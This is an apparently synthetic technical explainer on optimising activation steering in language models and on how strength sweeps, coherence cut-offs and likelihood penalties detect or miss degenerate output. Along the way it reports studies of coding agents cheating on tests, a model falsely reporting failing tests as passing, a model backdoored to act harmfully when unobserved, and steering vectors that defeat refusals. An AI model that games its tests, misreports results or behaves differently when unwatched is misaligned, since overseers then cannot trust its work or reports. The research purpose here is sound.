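# Preventing degenerate outputs when optimising activation steering for language models

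## How steering is optimised and how it goes wrong

Activation steering methods change a language model's behaviour by editing its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it generates text. They usually leave the weights learned in training unchanged. For example, a developer who wants a coding agent to stop cheating on tests looks for a direction in activation space associated with cheating and shifts the activations in the opposite direction. This takes far less data than further training and takes little compute to run.

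Steering a model too hard, or in a badly chosen direction, can produce degenerate output, meaning text that loops, stops short, turns to nonsense or no longer answers the prompt. An automated search for a direction carries this risk because it keeps whatever raises its score, even if the resulting text is unreadable or useless. Researchers therefore constrain the search, often by checking how probable the steered text is under the original, unsteered model.

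### Activations and the steering equation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Both steps add their results to the list, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

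Steering adds one more term to that running total at a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Steering replaces an activation h with h + s·v, where v is the steering vector and s is the steering strength. A negative s steers in the opposite direction. Im and Li (2025) note in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the model computes all subsequent components and tokens from the edited activation, so a single addition at a middle layer affects every later layer and, through attention, the tokens that follow.

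The equation leaves several choices open, including where to add the vector and which units to use for its strength. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes adding it at every token position, one layer at a time, and trying every layer. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) express strength as a fraction of the length of the residual-stream vector, so 0.5 is a very large push. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) scale the vector to length one and then move a fixed distance along it. Some of their best results came at a strength of 16, which can't be compared directly with the 0.5 in *Breaking Bad*.

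Some methods replace the vector with a steering adapter, a small trained change to the weights with an adjustable coefficient. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trains an adapter whose coefficient runs from −1 (towards dishonesty, for example) through 0 (no change) to +1 (towards honesty). Nearly everything below applies to both vectors and adapters.

### Vectors from paired examples

The simplest way to get a vector involves no search. In contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced, the researcher prepares pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. A pair might be one multiple-choice question written out twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that refuses a request and once with the letter of the answer that complies. The researcher runs the model on both texts, records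 the activations at one layer, subtracts, and averages over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

Here h⁺ᵢ comes from the text that shows the behaviour and h⁻ᵢ from the text paired with it. An earlier method had used a single pair, but Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds because accidental differences between the texts in each pair tend to cancel out in the average.

Im and Li prove that, of all constant vectors v, this average gives the smallest mean squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. The result is modest, since the mean of any set of points has this property, and it concerns only the activations, not the text the model then writes. In experiments on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the average difference beat a classifier's direction and two versions of principal component analysis, which picks the direction in which the data vary most. For refusal,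 the model put 87.5% probability on the right answer letter with the average difference, 79.2% with the classifier and about 65% with the other two. But each question had only two possible answers, so the experiments don't test whether steering makes the model ramble.

### Token probability, perplexity and coherence

A language model gives each token in a text a probability conditional on all the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities. That product is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so researchers take logarithms. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token, also called its surprisal, is minus the log of its probability. It is near zero when the probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean NLL per token.

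If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their NLLs are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 (using natural logarithms). The mean NLL is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the third token instead had a probability of 0.001, the mean NLL would rise to 3.00 and the perplexity to 20. In a text of three hundred tokens, one such token would barely change either number.

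A useful check on steered outputs needs a fixed model outside the intervention, because a steered model tends to give high probability to text it has just generated. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (2025) describes how Dunefsky and Cohan used a base model, meaning the model as it was before training to follow instructions. They had been steering a small Gemma model that corrects itself when someone starts its answer with a falsehood. For example, if the answer began by saying that Albert Einstein was best known as a musician, the model would write "Just kidding!" and go on to physics. Steering removed the "Just kidding!", but the model then switched from the falsehood to the truth without comment. Measured by surprisal, which is higher for text the base model gives lower probability, these answers looked nearly as normal as wholly truthful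 ones, while answers that stuck to the false story were by far the most surprising. Many readers would find the unexplained switch stranger than a consistent false story, so likelihood only partly tracks good writing.

A coherence score instead comes from a reader, usually another language model, that rates a text for readability and relevance. Meek and colleagues used the model GLM-5 to identify degenerate answers, and it marked 4% of the unsteered model's answers as degenerate. Any figure for a steered model needs to be compared with a baseline like this. A coherence score also doesn't measure whether the steering worked, because a fluent answer that shows no effect of the intervention can get full marks.

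### Vectors found by gradient descent

Averaging takes very little compute, but there are two reasons to look for something better. First, the paired examples may not exist. If a model behaves well on every prompt its developers have tried and badly on some they have not, they have no examples of bad behaviour to contrast with the good. Dunefsky and Cohan tested such a case with a model trained to pick harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was watching. Earlier researchers, restricted to prompts on which the model behaved well, had found a contrastive vector that produced harmful choices both when added and when subtracted. The best vector that Dunefsky and Cohan optimised on one benign prompt turned 93.4% of benign choices harmful when added, and 83.4% of harmful choices benign when subtracted. Second, directions computed by averaging often fail even where examples are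 plentiful. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviour datasets and found steering less reliable where the differences between paired activations point in inconsistent directions, which suggests that no single direction represents the behaviour well. Clark distinguishes directions that separate examples from directions that control behaviour. A direction can separate honest prompts from dishonest ones without being one the model uses to generate text.

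To find a steering vector, the researcher freezes the model's weights, starts from a random vector and runs the model with that vector added to its activations. The run yields a value for the steering objective, which is the quantity to be raised or lowered. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each number in the vector would affect the objective, and the optimiser adjusts the vector to improve it. The process repeats with the updated vector.

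The objective is often a likelihood. In promotion steering the optimiser raises the probability of a chosen text; in suppression steering it lowers one; mixed steering does both. Meek and colleagues, who wanted to stop a coding agent from cheating, collected 108 sentences in which the agent had committed itself to a cheat, and paired each with six sentences declining to cheat. For a promoted text with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is the NLL under the steered model:

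L⁺ = −Σ log p(yₖ)

For a suppressed text it is

L⁻ = −Σ log(1 − p(yₖ))

which is small when every token of the unwanted sentence has become improbable. Both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Gradient descent lowers the two together, and the researchers drop each sentence from the objective while its loss is below a target.

This objective measures the probability of certain sentences, but an agent could in principle announce its honesty and then cheat anyway. To test whether steering prevented cheating, the researchers ran the agent on programming problems with corrupted tests, which no honest solution can pass. Without steering, it cheated in 27% of 60 runs and submitted an honest attempt in 60%. With an optimised vector at strength 16, it never cheated and submitted an honest attempt in 92% of runs. On the original, solvable versions of the problems,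 its success rate went from 75% to 82%, a difference well within the noise. In Dunefsky and Cohan's refusal experiments, too, a vector evidently changed more than the probability of one string. Optimised on a single prompt to promote a compliant answer, it led a Llama model to comply with 93.1% of harmful test requests, compared with 30.0% when the model's answer was started with a compliant phrase instead.

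Optimisation is still not a safe default, because its results can depend heavily on the training example and it may improve little on a vector computed from contrastive data. In a companion experiment with 24 optimised vectors, each trained on one example, only three raised compliance above 70%. In the experiment by Meek and colleagues, a vector computed from the same pool of agent transcripts also reduced cheating to zero, with 78% honest submissions. At a lower strength, it allowed 2% cheating and 88% honest submissions, which is close to the optimised result given 60 runs per setting.

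### Too strong a push, and the wrong direction

A steered model can fail because the steering is too strong, even when its direction is right. A moderate strength produces the wanted behaviour, but a much higher one gives the later layers activations unlike any in training, and the text deteriorates. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw generation start to exceed its time limit at high positive strengths, in about a fifth of requests at +0.5. Trying a range of strengths usually exposes this kind of failure, and reducing the strength fixes it. An optimiser can also cause it if it is free to lengthen the vector, since a longer vector steers more strongly, so Meek and colleagues capped the length after every step.

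The other failure is gaming the objective, where the optimiser finds a direction that scores well without producing the wanted behaviour. Reducing the steering strength then only weakens the wrong effect. Clark's adapter, for example, is trained to make the coefficients +1 and −1 shift the model's activations in opposite directions, one towards honesty and one away from it. If the objective required only that the two shifts be opposite, the optimiser could satisfy it with shifts at right angles to honesty, which would control something else. Clark therefore scores each shift by its alignment with a reference axis taken from honest and dishonest prompts. Clark also gives more weight to dimensions where the two settings are far apart relative to the scatter within each. An optimiser could improve that ratio by shrinking the scatter instead of moving the settings apart, so Clark blocks the gradient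 from flowing through these weights.

Off-axis steering can game the objective and still leave the text fluent, in which case neither perplexity nor a coherence score will detect it. Inspecting the vector may not help either. Meek and colleagues identified the tokens that each of their vectors favours. The computed cheating direction favoured words such as "trick" and "disguised", but the optimised vectors favoured digits, punctuation and unrelated fragments, even though they worked.

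The two failures have different causes, but their symptoms can overlap. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues computed a vector, without optimisation, from short stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, and subtracted it from a Qwen model facing a coding task with contradictory tests. Unsteered, the model cheated 97% of the time. At a strength of −0.25, cheating fell to 39% and the model still identified the contradiction. At −0.5, cheating fell to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model no longer registered the failure and repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed, so it had no reason to cheat. These reports were readable, and the usual control, a solvable version of the task, missed the problem. The model succeeded in all 20 control runs, where a report that the tests had passed was correct. The cause was excess strength, but the result looked like a gamed objective, and an optimiser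 minimising the cheating rate would have chosen −0.5 over −0.25.

### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

"Reward hacking" has two meanings in the literature, and both can appear in work on steering. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues and Meek and colleagues use it to mean task reward hacking, in which a model or agent cheats on its task, for instance by editing a test or hard-coding the expected answer. Steering is supposed to reduce this behaviour. Clark writes that some adapter designs reward-hacked, meaning that the optimiser lowered its training loss without producing useful control over the model. This second kind, gaming the objective, can happen whatever behaviour the steering targets.

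A project that steers against cheating is exposed to both, because an agent can have a low cheating rate without being honest, for example by never submitting any work. Meek and colleagues counted honest submissions separately and did not treat missing answers as honest. This mattered for one of their optimised vectors, which they applied by limiting activations along its direction instead of adding a constant. It reduced cheating to zero, as the vector at strength 16 had, but 75% of runs produced honest submissions and the remaining quarter had neither a cheat nor an honest attempt.

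## What happens to text as steering gets stronger

Researchers run a strength sweep to find how strongly they can steer a model before its text degrades. They fix the steering vector, generate answers to the same prompts at a series of strengths, and score each batch for the target behaviour and text quality. The sweeps below use vectors that weren't optimised against the text they produced, so the results show the effect of strength alone. Strengths aren't directly comparable across studies because the teams scale their vectors differently.

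### Repetition, truncation and invented facts

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) sorts the failures of one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, into repetition collapse, where the text loops, and truncation collapse, where it stops short. The study sets a numerical criterion for each type and applies both to open-ended answers steered with contrastive vectors for seven behaviours relevant to alignment. Collapse sets in abruptly, and how easily it happens depends on the behaviour and on whether the vector pushes towards it or away from it. A developer therefore can't reuse one safe strength for every vector in a model, or even for the same vector with its sign reversed.

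In the study, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and preserved the steering effect. One plausible reason is that the start of an answer sets its direction, which the model can then follow without further steering.

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, ran a much broader sweep on summaries, using thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The summaries covered three datasets: chat dialogues (SAMSum), news articles (NEWTS) and scientific papers (arXiv). Their vectors changed the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of a summary at strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 documents per setting. Quality fell substantially in every model once the strength passed 2 in either direction.

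They also checked their automatic measures by having GPT-5 mini rate summaries from 0 to 1. The summaries came from a readability sweep, in which positive strengths push towards simpler language. Distinct-2 is the share of adjacent word pairs in a text that are unique, so it falls as the text becomes more repetitive.

| Strength | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
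| −5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Fluency halves between strengths 1 and 2, with no gain in simplicity. The simplicity rating rises from 0.80 to 0.94 at strength 0.5 and never goes higher.

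Braun and colleagues describe two stages of decline. The model first invents facts that suit the steering direction, then at higher strengths repeats words associated with it. In one example, the unsteered Llama 1B model summarised a news article about the airline Finnair, which drew criticism on social media and had to retract a claim that it avoided Ukrainian airspace. Steered towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the same model wrote that Finnair had won praise for reassuring its passengers. The sentences were mostly readable, so a fluency check alone could have missed the false claim. The stages don't always occur in this order. In the table, fluency at strength 1.5 has already fallen further than faithfulness, and the researchers found invention much more common when steering for sentiment than for readability.

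Steering alone had no useful range for toxicity. The vector did not affect the toxicity of Llama 8B's summaries below a strength of 2, but by then their quality had dropped significantly, and the output often became a loop of toxic words. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which the vector overcame only by pushing activations far outside their normal range. Adding an instruction to use toxic language produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths. Prompting also helped with harmless traits. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as 1.5 without one, which suggests trying a prompt before raising the strength when a stronger effect is needed.

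### When a low score means broken text

A sweep that records only the target behaviour can badly mislead. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector alone would do the same. They took a vector from a copy of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained to write insecure code, and added it to the original model. They then gave the steered model harmful requests and counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model found it harmful and rated its coherence above 50 out of 100.

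The rate of misaligned answers was 0.32% at strength 1, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and zero at 5. Mean coherence fell from 94.05 at strength 1 to 4.30 at strength 5, where 4 of 313 answers passed the coherence threshold. Misaligned answers were rare at strength 1 because the steering was too weak to have much effect, and absent at strength 5 because the model could no longer write coherently. Cao and colleagues warn against reading the zero at strength 5 as a return to safety. Developers who steer against a behaviour such as cheating have the same problem, because looping text doesn't contain that behaviour either.

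The exact shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain, because the main results give a different figure, 23.32%, for the same model at strength 3 on what appears to be the same set of requests, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But the collapse at strength 5 is too large for this discrepancy to matter. The collapse is also relevant to the early-token remedy, because the team's main setup already restricted steering to the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. Steering only early tokens seems to let a model tolerate stronger steering, but still only up to a limit.

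The same rise and fall appears across a much wider range of behaviours. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including pirate talk, punctuation habits, personality traits, deception and imitations of Marie Curie. They tried strengths from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Trait expression typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, although stronger steering increased the expression of a few formatting habits. Coherence and relevance to the question fell as strength increased, approaching zero at the largest strengths.

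Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, apparently including steering strengths at which the text was already degenerate, whereas prompting has no strength setting that can be raised too far. The gap therefore shows how much careless steering reduces coherence and relevance, and probably overstates the reduction at a well-chosen strength.

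Bas and Novak also looked for a way to predict which vectors would work well without generating text. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with trait expression (r = −0.045). Vectors computed from larger datasets could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed, but finding the usable range still required a sweep.

Broken text can also inflate a target score. In the readability sweep by Braun and colleagues, a strength of −5 was meant to make summaries more complex. The judge rated these summaries 0.02 for simplicity, the most extreme rating in the sweep, and 0.24 for fluency. Because broken text is hard to read, −5 was the most successful setting on the readability measure alone.

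### Loss of diversity

A coherence score applies to one answer at a time, so it can't detect when a model gives a hundred readable answers that are nearly the same. This matters if the steered text will be used as training data, as planned in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues wanted examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, so they steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. For each concept they computed vectors in four ways, tried ten strengths, and generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 100 prompts.

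Deshpande and colleagues measured the variety of vocabulary within each answer, and measured variety across the whole set by how far a compression program could shrink it, since similar answers compress well. Variety across the set fell as steering got stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as low as −0.93, but rose for sycophancy in the 7B model (+0.73). Variety within single answers also fell in seven of eight combinations, though the correlation was close to zero for unfaithfulness and toxicity. They conclude that steering harms variety across the set more than within single answers. Their correlations support a steadier decline across the set, but correlations don't show how large the loss is, and compression is sensitive to answer length even after the truncation they applied.

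The researchers then trained detectors on steered answers from the 7B model and tested them on real examples. Only 29 of 112 detectors beat the ones trained on answers obtained by prompting, and performance didn't rise steadily with steering strength. For unfaithfulness, a combined score for steering success and coherence did not predict the best setting (r = −0.05). Adding a measure of diversity raised the correlation to as much as 0.27, which is still weak with 28 settings. For sycophancy, adding diversity raised the correlation from 0.38 to at most 0.43. Diversity is worth measuring when the developer needs many different outputs, but there is only modest evidence that it identifies the right strength.

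The smaller OLMo model also did better on an overall score combining success, coherence and variety within answers. It was significantly ahead in 8 of 16 comparisons and behind in 2. Braun and colleagues instead found that larger models degraded less at high strengths. The studies differ in models, tasks and the number of layers steered, so model size doesn't reliably predict how much steering a model can take.

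### Choosing a strength by a coherence cut-off

The simplest safeguard is to discard every setting whose text scores too low and take the one with the most target behaviour among the rest. If T(s) is the average score for the target behaviour at strength s, and C(s) the average coherence score, the rule is

choose s to maximise T(s), subject to C(s) ≥ c

where c is the cut-off. However much the target behaviour increases, it can't compensate for coherence below c.

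Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used this rule in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* to tune vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, sarcasm and bullet points, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4.1 mini scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. The researchers raised the coherence threshold from the 50 generally used in earlier work to 75, to exclude repetitive or incoherent text more reliably.

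Their procedure starts with a coarse search over two layers, 16 and 20, and whole-number strengths from 1 to 5. The model answers five randomly chosen questions at each of the ten settings. Among settings with average coherence of at least 75, the one with the highest average trait score becomes the anchor. A finer search at the anchor's layer then tries strengths within 0.5 of the anchor's, in steps of 0.1, and selects a setting by the same rule. The search ends early if any setting reaches a trait score of 90 with coherence of at least 75.

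Suppose strengths of 2, 3 and 4 at layer 16 give trait scores of 40, 65 and 85, with coherence at 92, 81 and 60, and no other setting does better. The rule excludes strength 4 despite its high trait score and makes 3 the anchor. The finer search covers 2.5 to 3.5 and might select 3.2, where the trait score is 70 and coherence is 76. The whole procedure tests at most 20 different settings, which requires about a hundred answers if the model answers each question once, so it takes little enough compute to repeat for every vector.

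But the rule tends to select settings close to the point of failure. Trait expression usually rises with strength until the text starts to break, so the best permitted setting is often the strongest one that still passes. If collapse is abrupt, as it was in Llama 3.1 8B, a small error in the coherence estimate can lead the rule to choose a strength that breaks the text. Five questions give a noisy estimate, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours settings that scored well by chance. When Subbiah and colleagues evaluated the tuned vectors with the same judge and the same kind of questions they had used for tuning, some traits still produced incoherent text and others barely appeared. Incoherence was more common in Qwen, and missing traits were more common in Llama.

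### What a coherence cut-off misses

An average coherence score can be acceptable even when some answers are incoherent. For example, four answers that score 95 and one that scores zero average 76, which passes. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into edits to a model's internal features. They tested one setting for each of 14 requests on 171 multiple-choice exam questions and asked the models to explain their reasoning. On Llama 70B, coherence averaged 3.89 out of 5 with Auto Steer, compared with 4.94 with prompting. The median with Auto Steer was still about 4, but some answers scored far lower.

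Steering also produced less accurate answers than prompting. On the 70B model, accuracy was 73% with Auto Steer and 87% with prompting. On the 8B model, it was 46% and 66%. The least coherent answers were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy for single answers was only about 0.3, so a coherence cut-off is a weak substitute for testing whether the model can still do its task. An average coherence score can also hide incoherent answers, so a developer can require both a minimum average and a minimum share of answers that pass. Cao and colleagues did something similar by applying their coherence threshold to each answer separately.

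The judge can be wrong too. The trait judge that Subbiah and colleagues used had agreed well with human raters on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but these traits have little in common with rhyme or bullet points. Bas and Novak warn that a judge may score a caricature of a trait above a subtler expression of it. They also treated an answer as missing if the judge refused to score it or gave no clear number. If broken text causes more of these failures, leaving those answers out makes the average look better than it should.

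Using perplexity instead of a judge also has problems. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Creative Collision*, steered a 14-billion-parameter model as it wrote short film scenes. They used one vector for Steven Spielberg's moral tone, one for Martin Scorsese's, and mixtures of the two, at strengths from 0.5 to 2, and measured perplexity under the unsteered model. At high strengths, perplexity reached about 28 with the Spielberg vector and 20 with the Scorsese vector, but at strength 2 it was only 8 or 9 for two of the mixtures.

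Part of the difference arises because an equal mixture of the two vectors is shorter than either one. Both vectors have length one, and the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.29, so the mixture has length √((1 + 0.29)/2), or about 0.80. A nominal strength of 2 is then a push of only 1.6. But Sahoo and Shenk also found that these mixtures produced very long run-on sentences at high strengths. They report averages of 280–305 tokens per sentence, which can't be literally right because they capped each scene at 200 tokens. If the run-on sentences are real, the text had low perplexity despite a serious fault in the writing. Repetitive text can also score well on likelihood, for reasons explained in the next section.

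A steering strength that works on one task may also fail on another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their vectors on short general questions, then applied them to summaries and emails. Trait expression changed considerably. It fell sharply for second-person writing and header use, and rose for tweet style. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since the new tasks used a different judge and scale.

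The result for combined vectors is clearer because the questions and the judge stayed the same. The researchers applied pairs of individually tuned vectors at the same time. Three methods reused the strengths from the separate searches, and average coherence fell to 37–48 in Qwen and 48–65 in Llama, all well below 75. Two other methods scaled the vectors to equal length, averaged them and applied a new shared strength. These kept coherence between 76 and 97, but trait expression was 20 to 40 points lower than with single vectors. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the exact combination a developer plans to use. This is one reason to adjust strength during generation, as some methods in a later section do.

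Sweeps give good evidence that strong steering breaks text, and they roughly locate the breaking point for a given vector, model and set of prompts. They are much weaker evidence about optimised steering. A sweep tests a few points along one fixed direction, while an optimiser can change thousands of numbers in the vector and check the result at every step, so it has far more chances to find text that the judge rates at 76 but a human reader would reject. None of these teams trained a vector against a coherence cut-off, so their results don't show whether an optimiser would produce bad text that still passes it. Some of the vectors tuned by Subbiah and colleagues failed even though their search had only 20 settings to choose from, which is a reason for caution.

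## What likelihood constraints can and cannot rule out in theory

A coherence cut-off only filters steering settings after they have been chosen. An optimiser needs a constraint in its objective so that the constraint can affect the direction of each step. Likelihood is a natural candidate because one run of the unsteered model gives a probability for every token in a text.

### The constrained problem

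Let J(v) be the steering score of a vector v, and L(v) the mean NLL per token that the unsteered model gives to text written by the steered model. The problem is then

maximise J(v), subject to L(v) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. With natural logarithms, the unit of NLL is the nat, and the examples below use a limit of 2.6 nats. Another common version replaces L(v) with a distance D(v) between the next-token probabilities of the two models and requires D(v) ≤ ε. Sampling a token blocks backpropagation, so developers who want a gradient often compute this distance along fixed texts instead of along text the steered model has just written.

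Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, recommend choosing a strength much as a coherence cut-off does, but with a "quality budget", such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy, in place of the judge's score. Their cross-entropy is the mean NLL that the steered model gives to ordinary text, so it runs the check in the opposite direction from L(v). For a simplified, perfectly trained model steered with an average-difference vector, they prove that the cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength near zero:

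increase in cross-entropy ≈ k × s²

The constant k is never negative and is larger when the vector favours some of the likely next tokens much more than others. In experiments on eleven language models, the curve had this U shape near zero and then levelled off at large strengths. It levels off because transformers rescale their activations before using them, so a very large vector outweighs the prompt and the next-token probabilities approach fixed values that depend only on the vector.

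If the score rises in proportion to s while the likelihood penalty rises with s², a small enough push always improves the overall objective, however heavily the developer weights the penalty. On the curve's plateau, the text is already ruined, but increasing s or reducing it slightly barely changes the penalty. A likelihood term therefore does little to correct a vector that has reached the plateau.

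Another formulation holds the wanted change fixed and minimises all other changes. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) proves that a method called dual steering does this when a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, defines the target concept. Of the points where the probe gives the desired reading, dual steering finds the one that least disturbs the probabilities unrelated to the concept. Ordinary vector addition can make an unrelated word, such as "friend", more likely. However, the guarantee applies to whatever the probe detects. If a probe meant to detect honesty has learned something else, dual steering will change that instead, while still minimising other changes.

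### Penalties, barriers and gates

Developers can build the limit into the objective in several ways. The quantity g = L(v) − τ is negative inside the limit and positive outside it. A linear penalty subtracts λL from the score, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. A hinge penalty subtracts λ × max(0, g), which is zero until the text breaks the limit. A log barrier subtracts −(1/t) × log(−g), which is small well inside the limit and rises to infinity at its edge, more abruptly for larger t. A hard gate keeps the score unchanged if g ≤ 0 and sets it to zero otherwise.

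To compare them, suppose that the score rises by 3 points for every extra nat of NLL.

| Term | Slope of the cost inside the limit | Slope outside | Where the optimiser ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty, λL | λ | λ | far outside if λ = 2, far inside if λ = 5 |
| Hinge, λ max(0, g) | 0 | λ | far outside if λ = 2, at the limit if λ = 5 |
| Squared hinge, λ max(0, g)² | 0 | 2λg | 0.3 nats outside if λ = 5 |
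| Log barrier, −(1/t) log(−g) | 1/(t × distance to the limit) | undefined | 0.07 nats inside if t = 5 |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0, and the score's own slope vanishes | inside, but only by trial |

The linear penalty isn't tied to the limit τ. It subtracts a fixed amount per nat, so the optimiser accepts any change that raises the score by more than that. A hinge enforces the limit only if its weight exceeds the most the score can gain per nat. The developer rarely knows this value in advance, and it may change during the search. Squaring the hinge makes it smooth, but its slope is then zero at the limit, so the optimiser always settles slightly outside it.

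A gate sets the score to zero when a vector crosses the limit, so no score, however high, can outweigh a violation. But if one step of gradient ascent carries the vector over the limit, the search stops there, because small changes leave the score at zero and there is no gradient to follow. Gates suit searches that compare whole candidates, or a final check on finished vectors. The score must also be positive, because otherwise a candidate that fails the gate and scores zero would beat a readable one that scores −1.

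*Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) describes a further weakness of hinge-type penalties. Once the optimiser meets a constraint, the penalty and its gradient are both zero, so nothing stops the next step from breaking it again. With several constraints, the optimiser can oscillate, fixing one by breaking another and then doing the reverse. A log barrier penalises approaching the limit, but the standard version is undefined outside it, so training must start inside. Kervadec and colleagues therefore continue the barrier as a straight line of slope t from just inside the limit (g = −1/t²) outwards, which lets training start anywhere.

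They tested this on networks that outline objects in images. On prostate scans with several competing constraints, overlap with the correct outline was 0.813 with the extended barrier and zero with a penalty. The automatic weight for one of those constraints had risen to an average of 350 million after 200 passes through the data. With a single constraint on the size of the region, overlap was 0.823 with the extended barrier and 0.790 with a hinge whose weight rose automatically while the constraint was broken. A steering objective with one likelihood limit is closer to the single-constraint case, where the choice of method mattered much less. Steering also has an easy starting point, because a vector of length zero leaves the model unsteered. Many terms that developers call barriers are actually steep hinges, which are exactly zero inside the limit.

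All of these terms act on the same number, L or D, and a better-shaped term can't recover information that the number leaves out.

### Averages hide errors

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 95 have an NLL of 2 nats and 5 have an NLL of 12. The mean is (95 × 2 + 5 × 12)/100 = 2.5, so the answer stays under a limit of 2.6 on the mean. A token at 12 nats has a probability of about 1 in 163,000, and five of them are enough to insert a string of nonsense or reverse the meaning of a sentence.

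Averaging the squared NLLs helps, because the result is 11 for this answer but 6.25 for one in which every token has an NLL of 2.5. If the five bad tokens are adjacent, a 20-token moving average of the NLL reaches 4.5. A limit on the worst token is the strictest option, but it also rejects good text, because a surname or an unexpected but correct number can be very improbable too. Basing the limit on the worst tokens in unsteered answers to the same prompts is fairer.

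The problem gets worse in long texts. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that copy strings of 0s and 1s. It proves that if a transformer of a common type copies every prefix of some infinite string with complete certainty, it must also copy some strings wrongly while its mean NLL on the correct copy approaches zero. The proof relies on continuity, meaning that changing one symbol in a long enough prompt barely changes the model's predictions. A model that is sure of its copy of a thousand 0s will also write a thousand 0s when the last symbol should be a 1. If it gave that 1 a probability of one in a million, the error adds 13.8 nats to the total NLL, which is 0.014 per token over a thousand tokens.

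The same pattern appeared in a small transformer trained on copying and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the mean NLLs of the all-zero string and the string ending in one converged, while the chance of copying the latter correctly collapsed. Copying is an artificial task, but agents often write long outputs whose outcome depends on one token, such as a test threshold or the word "not".

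### Loops are probable

Language models learn to continue patterns, so once a phrase has appeared two or three times in a row, the most likely continuation is another repetition. Suppose a steered model writes 300 tokens by repeating a ten-token phrase, with a mean NLL of 3 nats per token the first time, 1 the second time and 0.1 from then on. The total is 30 + 10 + 28 = 68 nats, or 0.23 per token. The text is useless, but its mean NLL is far below both the limit of 2.6 and the mean NLL of a good answer.

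A one-sided gate therefore accepts loops, and a linear penalty on NLL rewards them, because lowering NLL keeps improving the objective even after the text is well within the limit. A hinge doesn't create this incentive, but it also doesn't prevent loops that raise the steering score.

*Mirostat* (2020), which concerns ways of sampling from ordinary, unsteered models, provides evidence for a limit on both sides. When the sampling rule kept only the few likeliest tokens, cross-entropy fell as the text went on and repetition increased, a pattern the paper calls the boredom trap. When the rule admitted too many tokens, cross-entropy rose and the text became incoherent, the confusion trap. Human text settled at a value in between. A two-sided gate applies the same idea to steering:

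τ_low ≤ L(v) ≤ τ_high

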